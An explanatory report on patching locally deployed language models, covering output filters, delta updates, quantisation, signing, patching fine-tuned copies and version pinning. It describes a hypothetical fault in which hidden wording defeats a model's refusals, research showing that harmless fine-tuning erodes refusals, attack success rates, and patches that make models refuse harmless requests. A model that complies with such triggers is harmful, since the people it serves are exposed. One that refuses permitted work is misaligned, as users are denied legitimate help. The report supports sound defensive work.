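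Changing a filter is usually the quickest option. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a system designed around this kind of fix. The model, called the Proposer, drafts a reply or an action. A separate Safety Oracle scores the draft for safety and estimates how uncertain that score is. The surrounding system measures how thoroughly people or automated tests have checked similar cases. An enforcement layer holds the draft for review if the score is too uncertain or similar cases have been checked too little, blocks it if the score is bad, and otherwise lets it through. To correct a fault, the maintainers change the Oracle, the thresholds or the record of checked cases, without changing the Proposer.

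At the bank, the Oracle would read every draft letter, and the patch might be a rule against asking customers for passwords. The patch would be tiny compared with a new checkpoint, and a person could read it, unlike a list of changed weights.

Malomgré and Simoens tried their system in two demonstrations. In the first, an Oracle with no Proposer scored the cells of a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and wrongly gave good scores to 4,927 of them. Twelve rounds of patches corrected all these errors without taking good scores from any of the 783 cells that deserved them. In the second, a mock assistant answered patients' messages. At first the system sent nine of fifteen cases for review. After two updates it sent none, allowing nine replies and blocking six. Each update was tested on the same fifteen cases, so the results show that the update process runs but give little evidence of how the patched Oracle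 would handle new cases. Malomgré and Simoens don't claim that the system is ready for production or clinical use.

A filter leaves the fault in the weights, so the hidden wording will still work if another of the bank's programs calls the model directly. The filter is therefore best used as a stopgap, or as a second layer after the provider has corrected the weights.

### How large is a delta update?

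A delta update sends only the weights that differ between two checkpoints. Vinjam and Narukulla say that minor updates, including safety patches, change 2–5% of the weights, and that sending only those weights cuts the download by 95–98%. They don't support either figure with a measurement.

The savings figure omits the positions of the changed weights, which the receiving machine also needs. If 2% of 70 billion weights change, the 1.4 billion new values take up 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes each, a saving of 98%. But Vinjam and Narukulla's design sends each value with its position (the index). With a four-byte index for each weight, the update grows to 8.4 gigabytes and the saving falls to 94%. If 5% of the weights change, the values alone take up 7 gigabytes, a saving of 95%, but values and indices together take up 21 gigabytes, a saving of 85%. A four-byte index can distinguish only about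 4.3 billion positions, so the update has to number the positions within each matrix separately.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which describes a way to copy new weights between machines during training, gives a general formula for the size of an update that contains only the changed weights. Each changed weight takes up six bytes in the update, compared with two in the full checkpoint, so if a fraction ρ of the weights changes, the update is 3ρ times the size of the checkpoint. The update is larger than the checkpoint once more than a third of the weights have changed.

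The sender can compress the update by storing each changed weight's distance from the previous one, which normally fits in two bytes, instead of its full position. *SparseRL-Sync* also assumes that compression shrinks the values to 60% of their size, so each changed weight takes 3.2 bytes. The table applies all three methods of counting to the bank's 140-gigabyte checkpoint.

| Weights changed | Values only | With four-byte indices | With compressed indices and values |
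|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8 GB | 8.4 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 4.8% | 6.7 GB | 20.2 GB | 10.8 GB |
| 5% | 7 GB | 21 GB | 11.2 GB |
| 31.5% | 44.1 GB | 132.3 GB | 70.6 GB |
| 90% | 126 GB | 378 GB | 201.6 GB |

The 4.8% and 31.5% rows come from real models. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and related methods, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. The 70-billion-weight version of Tulu 3, an open model, is the same size as the bank's model. A round of training on pairs of better and worse answers changed 4.8% of its weights, which is at the top of Vinjam and Narukulla's range. The model with 31.5% changed was a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from DeepSeek.

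The 90% row represents supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged, so a delta would be useless. They trace the difference mainly to the training data. Few weights change when the examples resemble what the model would have written anyway, even in supervised training, but most change when they don't, even with the method that altered so few in Tulu 3.

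That matters for a safety patch, which is meant to make the model write something it currently wouldn't. If the provider fine-tunes the bank's model on refusals written by its staff, the update may well be dense. If the provider instead rewards the model for refusals it already sometimes produces, the update will probably be sparser. Nobody seems to have measured this for a patch against a single fault.

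Much lower figures are also in circulation, but they measure the change per training step, and a release comes after hundreds or thousands of steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights stay the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of 0.6–1.2% per step in six open models.

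So few weights change in one step because of rounding. The common 16-bit format keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so a weight changes only if the adjustment is larger than roughly 1/256 of its value. Training makes much smaller adjustments, but the training machines keep a more precise copy of the weights in which these adjustments add up, and eventually many of the rounded values change too. The per-step figure therefore greatly understates the size of the delta for a full update.

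Mukherjee and colleagues' percentages may be a little low for an exact delta, because they counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. An exact delta has to include those differences. Vinjam and Narukulla, by contrast, suggest leaving out any difference below 0.0001. At the learning rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, a weight would have to move in the same direction for about thirty steps to pass that threshold, so the update could lose part of the fix. The bank would also end up with a checkpoint that nobody had tested.

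The size of the download hardly matters for the bank. Jiang and colleagues report that a 247-gigabyte checkpoint takes 750 seconds to transfer between two AWS regions, and the bank's checkpoint is a little over half that size. Even if its connection is several times slower, the bank will spend far longer testing and approving the update than downloading it. Small updates matter more to a provider that has to reach millions of laptops, or to a site with a poor connection.

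### Why a delta fails on a quantised copy

A delta works only on the version the provider computed it from. Jiang and colleagues encode most changes as a mask that marks which bits of the old value to flip, and flipping those bits in any other value produces nonsense. The provider can avoid this by sending the new value itself, but that doesn't help if the bank has quantised its model to 4 bits.

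A 4-bit copy cannot store a 16-bit value. It stores each weight as a short code, and a group of neighbouring weights shares a scale factor that turns the codes back into numbers. If one large weight in the group changes, the scale factor may change, and the codes of its neighbours may then change too, even if those weights stayed the same in the original. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with shared scale factors, and had to convert the affected weights in full and compare them again.

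Small changes cause the opposite problem. Suppose the sixteen codes in a group stand for numbers 0.01 apart, and the safety patch moves a weight by 0.0001, a hundredth of that gap. About 99 times out of 100, the weight keeps its old code and the change disappears. Whether enough of a patch survives to be useful is part of the larger question of how patches work on altered models.

The bank can avoid the problem by keeping the original 16-bit checkpoint on disk. It then applies the delta to that checkpoint, makes a new 4-bit copy with the same tool and settings as before, and tests the result. The provider could instead publish its own 4-bit version of each release and compute deltas between those versions, but customers who made their 4-bit copies with other tools would still have to download the full model.

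### Testing and signing

A provider can test a hosted model on the machines and software that will run it, then try the new version on 1% of real requests. For the bank, the provider tests the checkpoint on the provider's machines, and the bank has to test it again with its own software, numerical precision and letters. The bank needs to check that the model still summarises ordinary letters as well as before, using letters that only it can supply. It also needs to check that the hidden wording no longer works. The provider can supply the attack prompts for this, but anyone with a copy could use them to attack customers who haven't updated yet.

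The provider then computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the provider and that nobody has altered it since. Signing is good practice inside a hosting company, but when a file crosses the internet or is carried by hand, it is the main protection against a forged update, which could put any behaviour the forger liked into the bank's model.

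The faulty checkpoint also has a genuine signature, which remains valid for as long as the key does. An attacker who got into the bank's update system could present the old version as the latest, and a machine that checked only the signature would install it. Anti-rollback checks prevent this: the provider includes a version number in the signed information, and the machine records which version it has installed and rejects anything older.

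Malomgré and Simoens include both kinds of protection. Each update contains its starting version, the version it produces, a list of the failures that prompted it, the results of its regression tests (which check that things that used to work still do), and a signature. A machine may install the update only if the signature is valid, the test results are present and the starting version is on the permitted upgrade path. They designed these rules for updates to the Oracle, but the rules would suit weights just as well. If the bank runs version 7, it accepts an update from 7 to 8 and rejects one from 5 to 6. Checking the starting version also prevents the bank from applying a delta to the wrong weights. Both demonstrations concern the quality of the patches, and neither tests how well the update channel would resist an attacker.

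Anti-rollback checks cause problems when the new version turns out to be worse. Suppose version 8 removes the fault but garbles the bank's summaries. Malomgré and Simoens let the release manager return machines to the previous allowed version, but here that is version 7, which has the fault. The provider could instead sign a version 9 that combines version 7's weights with a filter against the hidden wording. Machines would accept it because its number is higher, the summaries would work again, and the bank would have some protection while it waits for a better fix.

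The bank's administrators control the software that makes these checks and can switch it off. The checks therefore protect the bank from outsiders and its own mistakes, but they don't protect the provider from the bank. Protecting the provider would take hardware that can prove which weights it has loaded.

### Delivery and installation

A host copies the new checkpoint to its own servers. The bank has to download it, or wait for somebody to bring it.

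For an air-gapped site, a complete checkpoint usually makes more sense than a delta. The full checkpoint fits on a portable drive, so a delta's smaller size saves little, and a site that has skipped two versions would have to apply every missing delta in order. The site must already hold the provider's public key, from a delivery it had reason to trust, because it can't look the key up. The site also can't check whether the provider has withdrawn a version since the courier left. The provider can include a signed list of withdrawn versions with each delivery, but the list will be as old as the delivery.

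Information about faults also has to reach the provider. If somebody at a classified site finds a fault, the report may need a security review before it can leave, and the prompt that triggered the fault may never be allowed out. If the prompt can't leave, the provider has to look for the fault from a description.

When the files arrive at the bank, the machine checks the signature and computes the hash. If the files are a delta, it should do so again on the full 140 gigabytes after applying the changes, to confirm that the result is identical to the provider's checkpoint. The result may not be identical if the delta contains differences between rounded numbers, because adding such a difference to the old number doesn't always give exactly the new one. Jiang and colleagues, like Miahi and Belilovsky, therefore never send such differences.

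An interruption can do more harm, because a power failure halfway through a delta may leave the machine with a mixture of old and new weights that matches neither version and whose safety behaviour nobody has tested. Restarting the update can make things worse, since flipping the same bits twice restores the old value. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by overwriting every changed weight with its new value on the second attempt. They have to update weights in place because their machines receive a new version after every training step. The bank changes versions only a few times a year, so it can build the new checkpoint beside the old one and switch over only after the hash matches.

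Activation is a separate step because a server keeps using the old weights in its memory until it loads the new ones. It would make sense for the bank to start with one server and a few employees, then move the rest over. Malomgré and Simoens recommend the same kind of staged release, with a way to return to the old version if the results get worse. A host can do this in the background for all its customers, but at the bank somebody has to approve each stage. Customers who delay approval create a separate problem.

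### Confirming that the fault has gone

A host can see which version answers each request and can watch attempts to use the hidden wording fail, but the bank's provider can't see either. It may know that somebody downloaded version 8, but not whether the bank has installed it or is using it.

The bank could have its servers report the hash of the weights they have loaded. The hash reveals nothing about anybody's letters, so the bank has little reason to refuse, although the provider has to trust the bank to report it honestly. The hash also shows only which version is running. To test whether the correction works in the bank's own installation, the provider could send a few hundred attack prompts for the bank to run, and the bank could return the number that the model refused.

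A good result would confirm the fix only on the servers that ran the test. Old copies of the model can remain on a backup, a developer's test machine, or the laptop of an analyst who made a 4-bit version and still uses it. The provider can't find these copies, so the bank needs its own list of where it has put the model.

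## Does a safety patch work on a model the customer has changed?

The bank may have changed one of the copies on its list. Suppose it has fine-tuned its 70-billion-parameter checkpoint on several thousand past replies so that drafts match the house style. The provider then releases its fix for the hidden wording, but it made the fix for the original weights and tested it on them.

A delta update won't install on weights that no longer match its starting version. Forcing it to install would overwrite the bank's training in the weights the delta changes and leave it in the rest. The bank needs a patch it can add to its own weights.

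If the bank applied the patch to its fine-tuned model, it would run the weights θ + Δu + Δp, where θ is the provider's original weights, Δu is the change from the bank's fine-tuning, and Δp is the change from the patch. The provider has tested θ + Δp and the bank has tested θ + Δu, but nobody has tested all three together. The combined model has to be safe and still write good letters.

### Why the effects need not add up

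Adding weights is simple arithmetic, but the effects of two changes don't simply add, because each layer of a network works on the output of the one before. Take a toy network with two weights, a = 2 and b = 3, that multiplies its input by one and then by the other. An input of 1 gives 6. If the customer raises a to 3, the output rises by 3. If the patch lowers b to 2, the output of the original network falls by 2. Adding the two effects suggests an output of 7, but the network with both changes gives 3 × 2 = 6. In general,

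(a + Δa)(b + Δb) = ab + bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb

The last term appears only when both changes are present, so neither party can find it by testing its own change. A large model has dozens of layers and a vast number of such terms.

Refusal also depends on a threshold. When a model receives a harmful request, it scores words that would begin a refusal and words that would begin an answer, and normally picks the one with the higher score. A patch that raises the refusal score by 3 is enough if the answer scored 1 higher, but if fine-tuning has widened that gap to 5, the model will still normally answer and users won't notice a difference.

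Two changes that work well separately can cancel each other out. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) built patches that a vendor could send to customers between major releases. Each patch consists of 50 artificial tokens whose values are tuned to steer the model. The customer's software places these tokens before every prompt, and the model's weights don't change. For Llama-2-7B, a patch is about 200,000 numbers, or 0.4 megabytes.

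Arif and colleagues tested one patch that cut the rate of toxic output from 100% to 43% on prompts chosen to provoke it, and another that cut a gender bias score from 0.66 to 0.01. When they averaged the two patches, the toxic rate returned to 100% and the bias score rose to 0.60. Training a single patch on both problems in turn worked better, with a toxic rate of 58% and a bias score of 0.03. Averaging halves each patch, so it is a harsher test than adding both patches to the weights in full. Still, a provider that issues two fixes separately has to test them together.

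### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

The bank's own training may have made the model less safe before any patch arrives. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists early follow-up studies. A Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on school maths problems, and one group found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to reduce safety the most.

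In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect by fine-tuning models on just 100 harmless examples. The models had refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning. Afterward, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) rose to 85.7% in the worst case. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

They then looked inside a fine-tuned model for the cause. The internal signal for refusing was still present and grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and went higher. This would explain why a few safety examples could restore the refusals, and why a fixed refusal-style prefix halved the attack success rate without changing the weights. This is good news for patches, since a patch may only have to restore the balance between the two signals.

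Other studies found less damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found in its experiments that training on ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest harm, and that the risk was greater when training taught a model to answer harmless questions it had tended to refuse. A bank could easily do this by accident if its fraud team asks how a scam works, the model refuses to explain, and an engineer adds training examples in which it answers.

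*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face and scored each one's resistance to harmful requests out of 100. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points below the official chat version on average, but one was 14 points worse and another 6 points better. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B had lost nothing on average, though they refused far more harmless requests than the original did. The sample includes some deliberately unsafe models, and one of the eight Llama models is the raw model from before chat training, so the averages don't show what happens to a typical customer's model. Because the results vary so much, the bank has to test its own model to learn whether fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

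### One patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi also built a patch, the Safety Direction Adapter, that needs no training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on, at the end of each prompt. For each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, that separates the two kinds of request. The patch for a weight matrix W in that layer is

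ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The term vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output along v, and λ sets how much of it to add back. With λ = 0.2, output along v grows by a fifth and everything at right angles to v stays the same. This holds only approximately on a derivative, because its matrices differ from those the provider used to compute the patch. The provider needs to compute the patch only once per original model, and customers can add it to any model they have fine-tuned from that original. For a model of one or two billion weights, finding the directions takes a minute or two on one older data-centre chip.

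The evaluation used 12,538 prompts from fifteen public benchmarks. It used part of each benchmark to find the directions and the rest for scoring. Three AI models voted on the answers. Each cell in the table gives the derivatives' average score before and after the patch, with the original chat model's score in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Derivatives of | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
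|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | 50.9 → 59.3 (55.8) | 56.1 → 59.1 (61.0) | 30.0 → 27.9 (27.4) | 7.3 → 7.3 (16.9) |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.7 → 68.2 (64.0) | 60.1 → 69.0 (62.3) | 26.3 → 24.4 (46.4) | 22.0 → 22.6 (31.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 66.0 → 67.2 (64.6) | 66.6 → 70.5 (74.9) | 31.3 → 26.9 (35.1) | 23.1 → 24.7 (36.5) |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 52.7 → 58.3 (55.0) | 66.6 → 69.6 (66.5) | 41.1 → 33.5 (44.6) | 43.0 → 40.5 (51.4) |

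Both safety scores rose in every family, which is impressive for a patch that needs so few resources. But a score of 59.3 means that roughly 41% of the harmful prompts still succeeded. The patched models also refused more harmless requests. At 27 billion weights, these refusals and a drop in knowledge and reasoning slightly lowered the overall average, despite the safety gains.

Three of the eight Llama derivatives scored lower overall with the patch than without it, which the averages don't show. One recovered when Han and Takahashi used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts when finding the direction, so the choice of prompts explains at least part of the problem. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the three judges all agreed on only 22% of answers, and relying on a single judge could change the result from a safety gain to a loss.

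Han and Takahashi tried two older patches, SafetyLock and RESTA, on the same eight Llama derivatives. SafetyLock's developers had reported that it cut harmful responses from about 60% to under 1% on models they had fine-tuned themselves. On the eight derivatives, which other people had made, it raised the safety score by 5.8 points but lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 13.8. A patch can evidently look much better on its developers' own test models than on other people's. RESTA matched the new patch's overall gain of 2.3 points.

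They advise testing each model with and without the patch before deciding whether to release it. They regard adding the patch without testing as a shortcut for low-stakes uses or a stopgap until someone can do an audit.

### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single fixed correction can repair every modified version of a model. They trained pairs of adapters for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned from the field's data alone, and the other from the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction that the unsafe adapter needed.

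Arazzi and colleagues compared these corrections across fields in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The corrections had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Knowing what would make the medical adapter safe is therefore almost no help in making the legal one safe.

This does not necessarily contradict the modest success of Han and Takahashi's family-wide patch, because the two studies measured different things. Arazzi and colleagues also found that repairing an adapter pushed the model's activations along a common refusal direction. A patch may have to strengthen much the same internal behaviour across adapters, even though each adapter needs different weight changes to produce it.

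Their method, NeWTral, trains neural networks to read an unsafe adapter's weights and predict the weights of its safe partner. A cautious translator makes small changes and preserves most of the expertise. An aggressive one changes more, and used alone it cost 23 points of accuracy on factual questions. For each matrix, a small router looks at simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of the weights, and chooses a number g between 0 and 1. The repaired matrix is

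W = (1 − g) · W_cautious + g · W_aggressive

Someone has to train the translators once for each base model, using many pairs of adapters. After that, repairing a new adapter takes one pass and needs no training data. This would suit local deployment well, because the provider could supply the translators and the bank could run them in its own building without showing anyone its letters or its adapter.

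Arazzi and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights on 1,760 prompts each. The average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13%. They report 88% "knowledge fidelity", which measures how closely the repaired adapter's answers resemble those of the unrepaired one. Accuracy on factual questions fell by 3.7 points on average.

The repair worked less well on the two models closest in size to the bank's. According to one of three automatic judges, the attack success rate fell from 65.8% to 17.0% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 60.3% to 19.1% on Qwen2.5-72B. Under the strictest judge, the rates after repair were 24.5% and 29.3%. Adapters whose original training included safety examples stayed below 2% on both models under every judge.

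All seven base models were pre-trained models without safety training, so NeWTral was adding refusals they had never had. The bank's model started with refusals and may have lost some, and restoring them is a different task. The effect was also smaller on fourteen adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, where the share of prompts that got a coherent harmful answer fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, one by 47 points, and the worst result was a rise of 6 points. NeWTral works only on adapters, so it can't help if the bank fine-tuned the whole checkpoint.

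### Preparing a patch for damaged models

Companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models face a similar problem, though they can see the resulting model. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) prepares one patch in advance for each base model and adds it to each customer's fine-tuned version. The patched model is the sum of the base, the user's update and the patch, much as above.

The researchers train the patch in rounds. In each round, they switch the patch off and train a simulated customer's model on one batch of harmful answers and one batch of ordinary tasks. They then freeze that model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch, both to refuse harmful requests and to keep doing the ordinary tasks. Each round damages the model a little more, so the patch has to work at every level of damage. The finished patch is a rank-64 adapter. For a model with 8 billion weights, it took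 21 minutes to prepare and 0.4 seconds to add to a customer's model.

Li and colleagues tested a safety patch on modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. To simulate customers' changes, they trained the models on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples, on harmless tasks (summarising dialogues, writing database queries and solving maths problems), or on a mixture. They then used a classifier to count the safe replies to a separate set of harmful requests.

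| Customer's training data | Safe replies without the patch | Safe replies with the patch | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 2–18% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Harmful examples and a harmless task | 1–20% | 94–100% | At most 1.7 points |
| A harmless task only | Not reported | Not reported | At most 0.5 points |

When Li and colleagues added the patch to the base model, its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.3 to 68.0.

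In the control experiment most relevant to the bank, they trained the same kind of patch on the unaltered base model only, then added it to an altered one. The share of safe replies rose from 9.6% to just 16.0%, compared with 100% under the full method. A provider that makes its fix for θ and sends it to everybody would be doing roughly the same thing. The altered model had been trained on harmful data, so a simple patch might work better after a bank's ordinary fine-tuning, but it would be unwise to count on that.

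TRACE assumes that the provider fine-tunes the model, adds the patch, and lets customers reach the finished model only through an interface. The bank instead does the fine-tuning and patching itself and holds the weights. It chooses its own training method and may then shrink the model to 4 bits. Li and colleagues report no tests on 4-bit copies and say it is unknown whether the method works on much larger models. Anyone at the bank who has both the patched weights and the patch can remove the patch by subtracting it. Because the bank applies the patch, only the bank can check the result.

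The bank's training data is presumably harmless, and the safety figures for that case are missing. Restoring refusals lost through harmless training is probably easier than undoing deliberate damage. Over-refusal may be the greater worry. The patch learns from a single stock refusal sentence, and Li and colleagues leave borderline requests to future work, though a bank whose staff regularly ask about fraud will have many of them.

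None of these experiments, including those on NeWTral and the Safety Direction Adapter, tested whether a patch for one newly discovered fault still works after a customer fine-tunes the model. These methods strengthen refusals in general, but the hidden wording defeats refusals that were working normally in the provider's original model.

### What a certificate can cover

Testing can't rule out a failure on a prompt the bank didn't try. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a way to calculate in advance how far the weights can move without breaking a stated requirement.

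They begin with a trained model θ, a score φ that measures how badly a model does on an example (lower is better), and a limit δ. They then look for a connected region T of possible weights, containing θ, in which every model θ′ satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over the kind of data the requirement covers. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ is 0.05, every model in the region is right at least 95% of the time.

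The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the customer uses, as long as the final weights are in the region. If they aren't, the customer can move them to the nearest point inside. In the simplest case the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. For example, if fine-tuning raises a weight to 0.60 and its limits are 0.48 and 0.53, the customer lowers it to 0.53.

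The certificate applies to the sum of all the changes. Suppose a weight may move by 0.03 in either direction, and the customer and the patch each raise it by 0.02. Either change alone would stay within the certified region, but together they raise the weight by 0.04, which is outside it. The bank would therefore have to check the original weights with both changes added, θ + Δu + Δp.

Several assumptions limit what this could do for the bank:

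- The starting model must already meet the requirement. A provider can't certify the faulty checkpoint as resistant to the hidden wording, so it would have to correct the model first and then compute a region around the corrected weights.
- Somebody has to state the requirement and the data in advance. A certificate for known kinds of harmful request doesn't cover a trick that nobody has thought of.
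- The average comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a calculated chance of being wrong.
- Finding the largest possible region is intractable. The method settles for a smaller one, and the fine-tuning the bank wants may lie outside it.

The experiments covered handwritten digits, small photographs, hate-speech classification and adaptation to new languages. These tasks are much narrower than refusing harmful requests in open conversation, where even writing down φ is hard. Certified updates for a 70-billion-parameter chat model are still a research idea.

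Limits on the weights also don't guarantee safety unless somebody has checked how the model behaves within them. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses limits that come from 4-bit rounding. Training can move each weight only within the interval of values that round to its original code. The new knowledge goes into a separate file, and subtracting that file restores the released model exactly. In one test, the researchers updated a published 8-billion-weight model six times in a row, and after every update all 6.9 billion constrained weights still rounded to their original codes.

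Even so, the updated model behaves differently. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points over a full cycle of updates. In another run, training went wrong and the model could no longer predict text at all, although every weight was inside its interval. Liu and colleagues therefore "do *not* claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model". The customer can still reliably return to the validated version.

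The same caution applies to any fine-tuned model, whether or not the original file is kept. The bank can show an auditor a genuine safety report from the provider and a matching hash for the original checkpoint, even though employees use a modified model that neither one covers. The bank should also record a hash of its own changes and keep test results for the original model with those changes applied.

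### Patch, retrain or refuse support?

If the bank has kept its training data and settings, its best option is to redo the fine-tuning on the provider's corrected checkpoint. It should mix in safety examples, because the new training could otherwise weaken the corrected refusals, as the old training may have weakened the original ones. In one of Arazzi and colleagues' comparisons, adapters trained with safety examples had an attack success rate of 2.0%, against 10.5% for adapters repaired with NeWTral, and preserved slightly more of the expertise. The bank then has to run the provider's attack prompts and its own letter tests on the retrained model. Developers of adapters for Apple's on-device model already retrain them when Apple updates the model.

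The bank could skip the training and attach its old adapter to the corrected checkpoint. The weights would then be θ + Δp + Δu, the same sum the bank would get by patching its fine-tuned model. This may work, but it needs the same tests as a patch.

Patching the fine-tuned model makes sense when retraining is impossible or too slow, for instance because the bank downloaded its adapter from someone else or has lost the training data. The bank should compare the model with and without the patch on harmful requests, on the hidden wording, on legitimate questions about fraud, and on its ordinary letters. An external filter can run in the meantime, since it doesn't depend on what fine-tuning did to the weights.

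A provider may prefer not to support altered models at all, because it can't see the bank's changes or test thousands of derivatives. But refusing would leave the fault in models that are still in use. The provider could instead support only the original model and give customers the corrected checkpoint, safety examples for retraining and attack prompts for testing. The bank would be responsible for testing its own derivative. The contract can divide the work this way, though the law may assign liability for an altered model differently.

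Patching a fine-tuned model is easier if the bank prepares before fine-tuning. It should train an adapter rather than overwrite the checkpoint, and keep the original weights, training data and settings. It needs the data to retrain and the original weights to separate its own changes from the provider's model.

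## What does holding a model at a fixed version gain and cost?

Every new version of a model has to be tested again, so a customer with a version that works usually wants to stay on it. Version pinning means keeping a system on one named version until the customer decides to change it. Customers of hosted models also pin versions, but the provider eventually switches their version off. Only the hypothetical bank can switch off the copy in its own data centre, so it can keep one version for as long as it likes.

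### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A program that uses a hosted model names the model in each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. The program then runs on a different model even though the customer hasn't changed its code. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in 2025 the company typically redirected its aliases within a week of a release and advised customers to use specific versions for serious work.

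A model's name doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the name ending in a date was the snapshot and the shorter name was an alias. Anthropic dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes confusion between the two as common. Anthropic doesn't change a snapshot's weights, and releases any update under a new name. A hosted customer can therefore keep the same weights, but Anthropic still changes the software around the model, including the safety classifiers, and warns that this occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly.

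Hosted snapshots also expire. OpenAI emails affected customers when it schedules a shutdown, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest possible retirement date for each current model. Amazon Bedrock has two sets of rules. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle* covers later ones.

| | Minimum notice before shutdown | Minimum time on offer | Exceptions |
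|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Faster if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Until a date listed for each model | Bedrock and Google's own Claude service set their own dates |
| Bedrock, earlier models | 6 months | 12 months | Price may rise after the first 3 months of notice |
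| Bedrock, later models | 6 months for most, 45 days for the rest | Until a date listed for most models | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception |

The companies don't always give the notice in the table. OpenAI told GPT-5 customers on 11 June 2026 that the model would shut down on 11 December, six months later. Customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months, from 14 October to 14 January, and OpenAI gave no reason. In three of its Asian Regions, AWS started the notice period for Claude 3 Haiku on 10 October and scheduled its shutdown for 13 November, 34 days later. Anthropic has the shortest standard notice of the three, and it gave Claude Opus 4.5 customers only the minimum of 60 days, from 23 November to 22 January.

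The same model can also remain available on one service after another retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on 30 November 2026, but Bedrock customers can use it until 8 April 2027. Some customers can arrange private access after a shutdown.

### What changes when the customer holds the files

AWS will remove Llama 3.1 70B, an open model the same size as the bank's, from Bedrock on 30 March 2027, but downloaded copies will keep working unchanged. If the bank ran a downloaded copy, it would not have to test a replacement by that date. It could also keep a version it had fine-tuned, whereas OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models along with the models they came from.

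But shutting down a hosted model also removes old faults. Once Anthropic has retired a version everywhere, nobody can exploit its weaknesses, and even customers who ignored every warning have had to move. OpenAI can also shorten its notice if a model turns out to be unsafe, so even customers who pinned that version have to move sooner. The bank's provider can't shut down a model the bank has downloaded, and can only announce that it has stopped supporting that version.

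### Reproducing a result

Suppose a customer of the bank complains about a letter that the model drafted eight months ago. If the bank has kept the prompt and the checkpoint, it can run the request again and check the output. It also needs the same serving software, numerical precision and sampling settings, because the output depends on these as well as on the weights.

Local customers have more control over how repeatable a model's output is. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and setting a number called the temperature to zero removes most of that randomness. Anthropic no longer accepts a temperature setting in the newest version of its interface and tells customers to guide the model through their prompts instead, but whoever runs the weights can still set it. Researchers who compare models over time also benefit from the repeatability of a fixed version, and Anthropic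 lists their loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models.

### What providers disclose after release

Pinning also protects a customer from unannounced changes. Researchers documented such changes in hosted models as early as 2023, when a study found that ChatGPT's behaviour had shifted over a few months. Those models are now outdated, but customers still have trouble finding out what has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measured how much providers disclose. It calls a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it, which includes adding a filter without changing the weights.

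Two researchers scored nine companies that offer their own models through an interface for developers. The scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on subjects such as version names, release notes, retirement rules and safety reports. One researcher answered the questions from public documents and ordinary use of the services, and the other audited the evidence. The average score was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

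| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Publish release notes | 8 |
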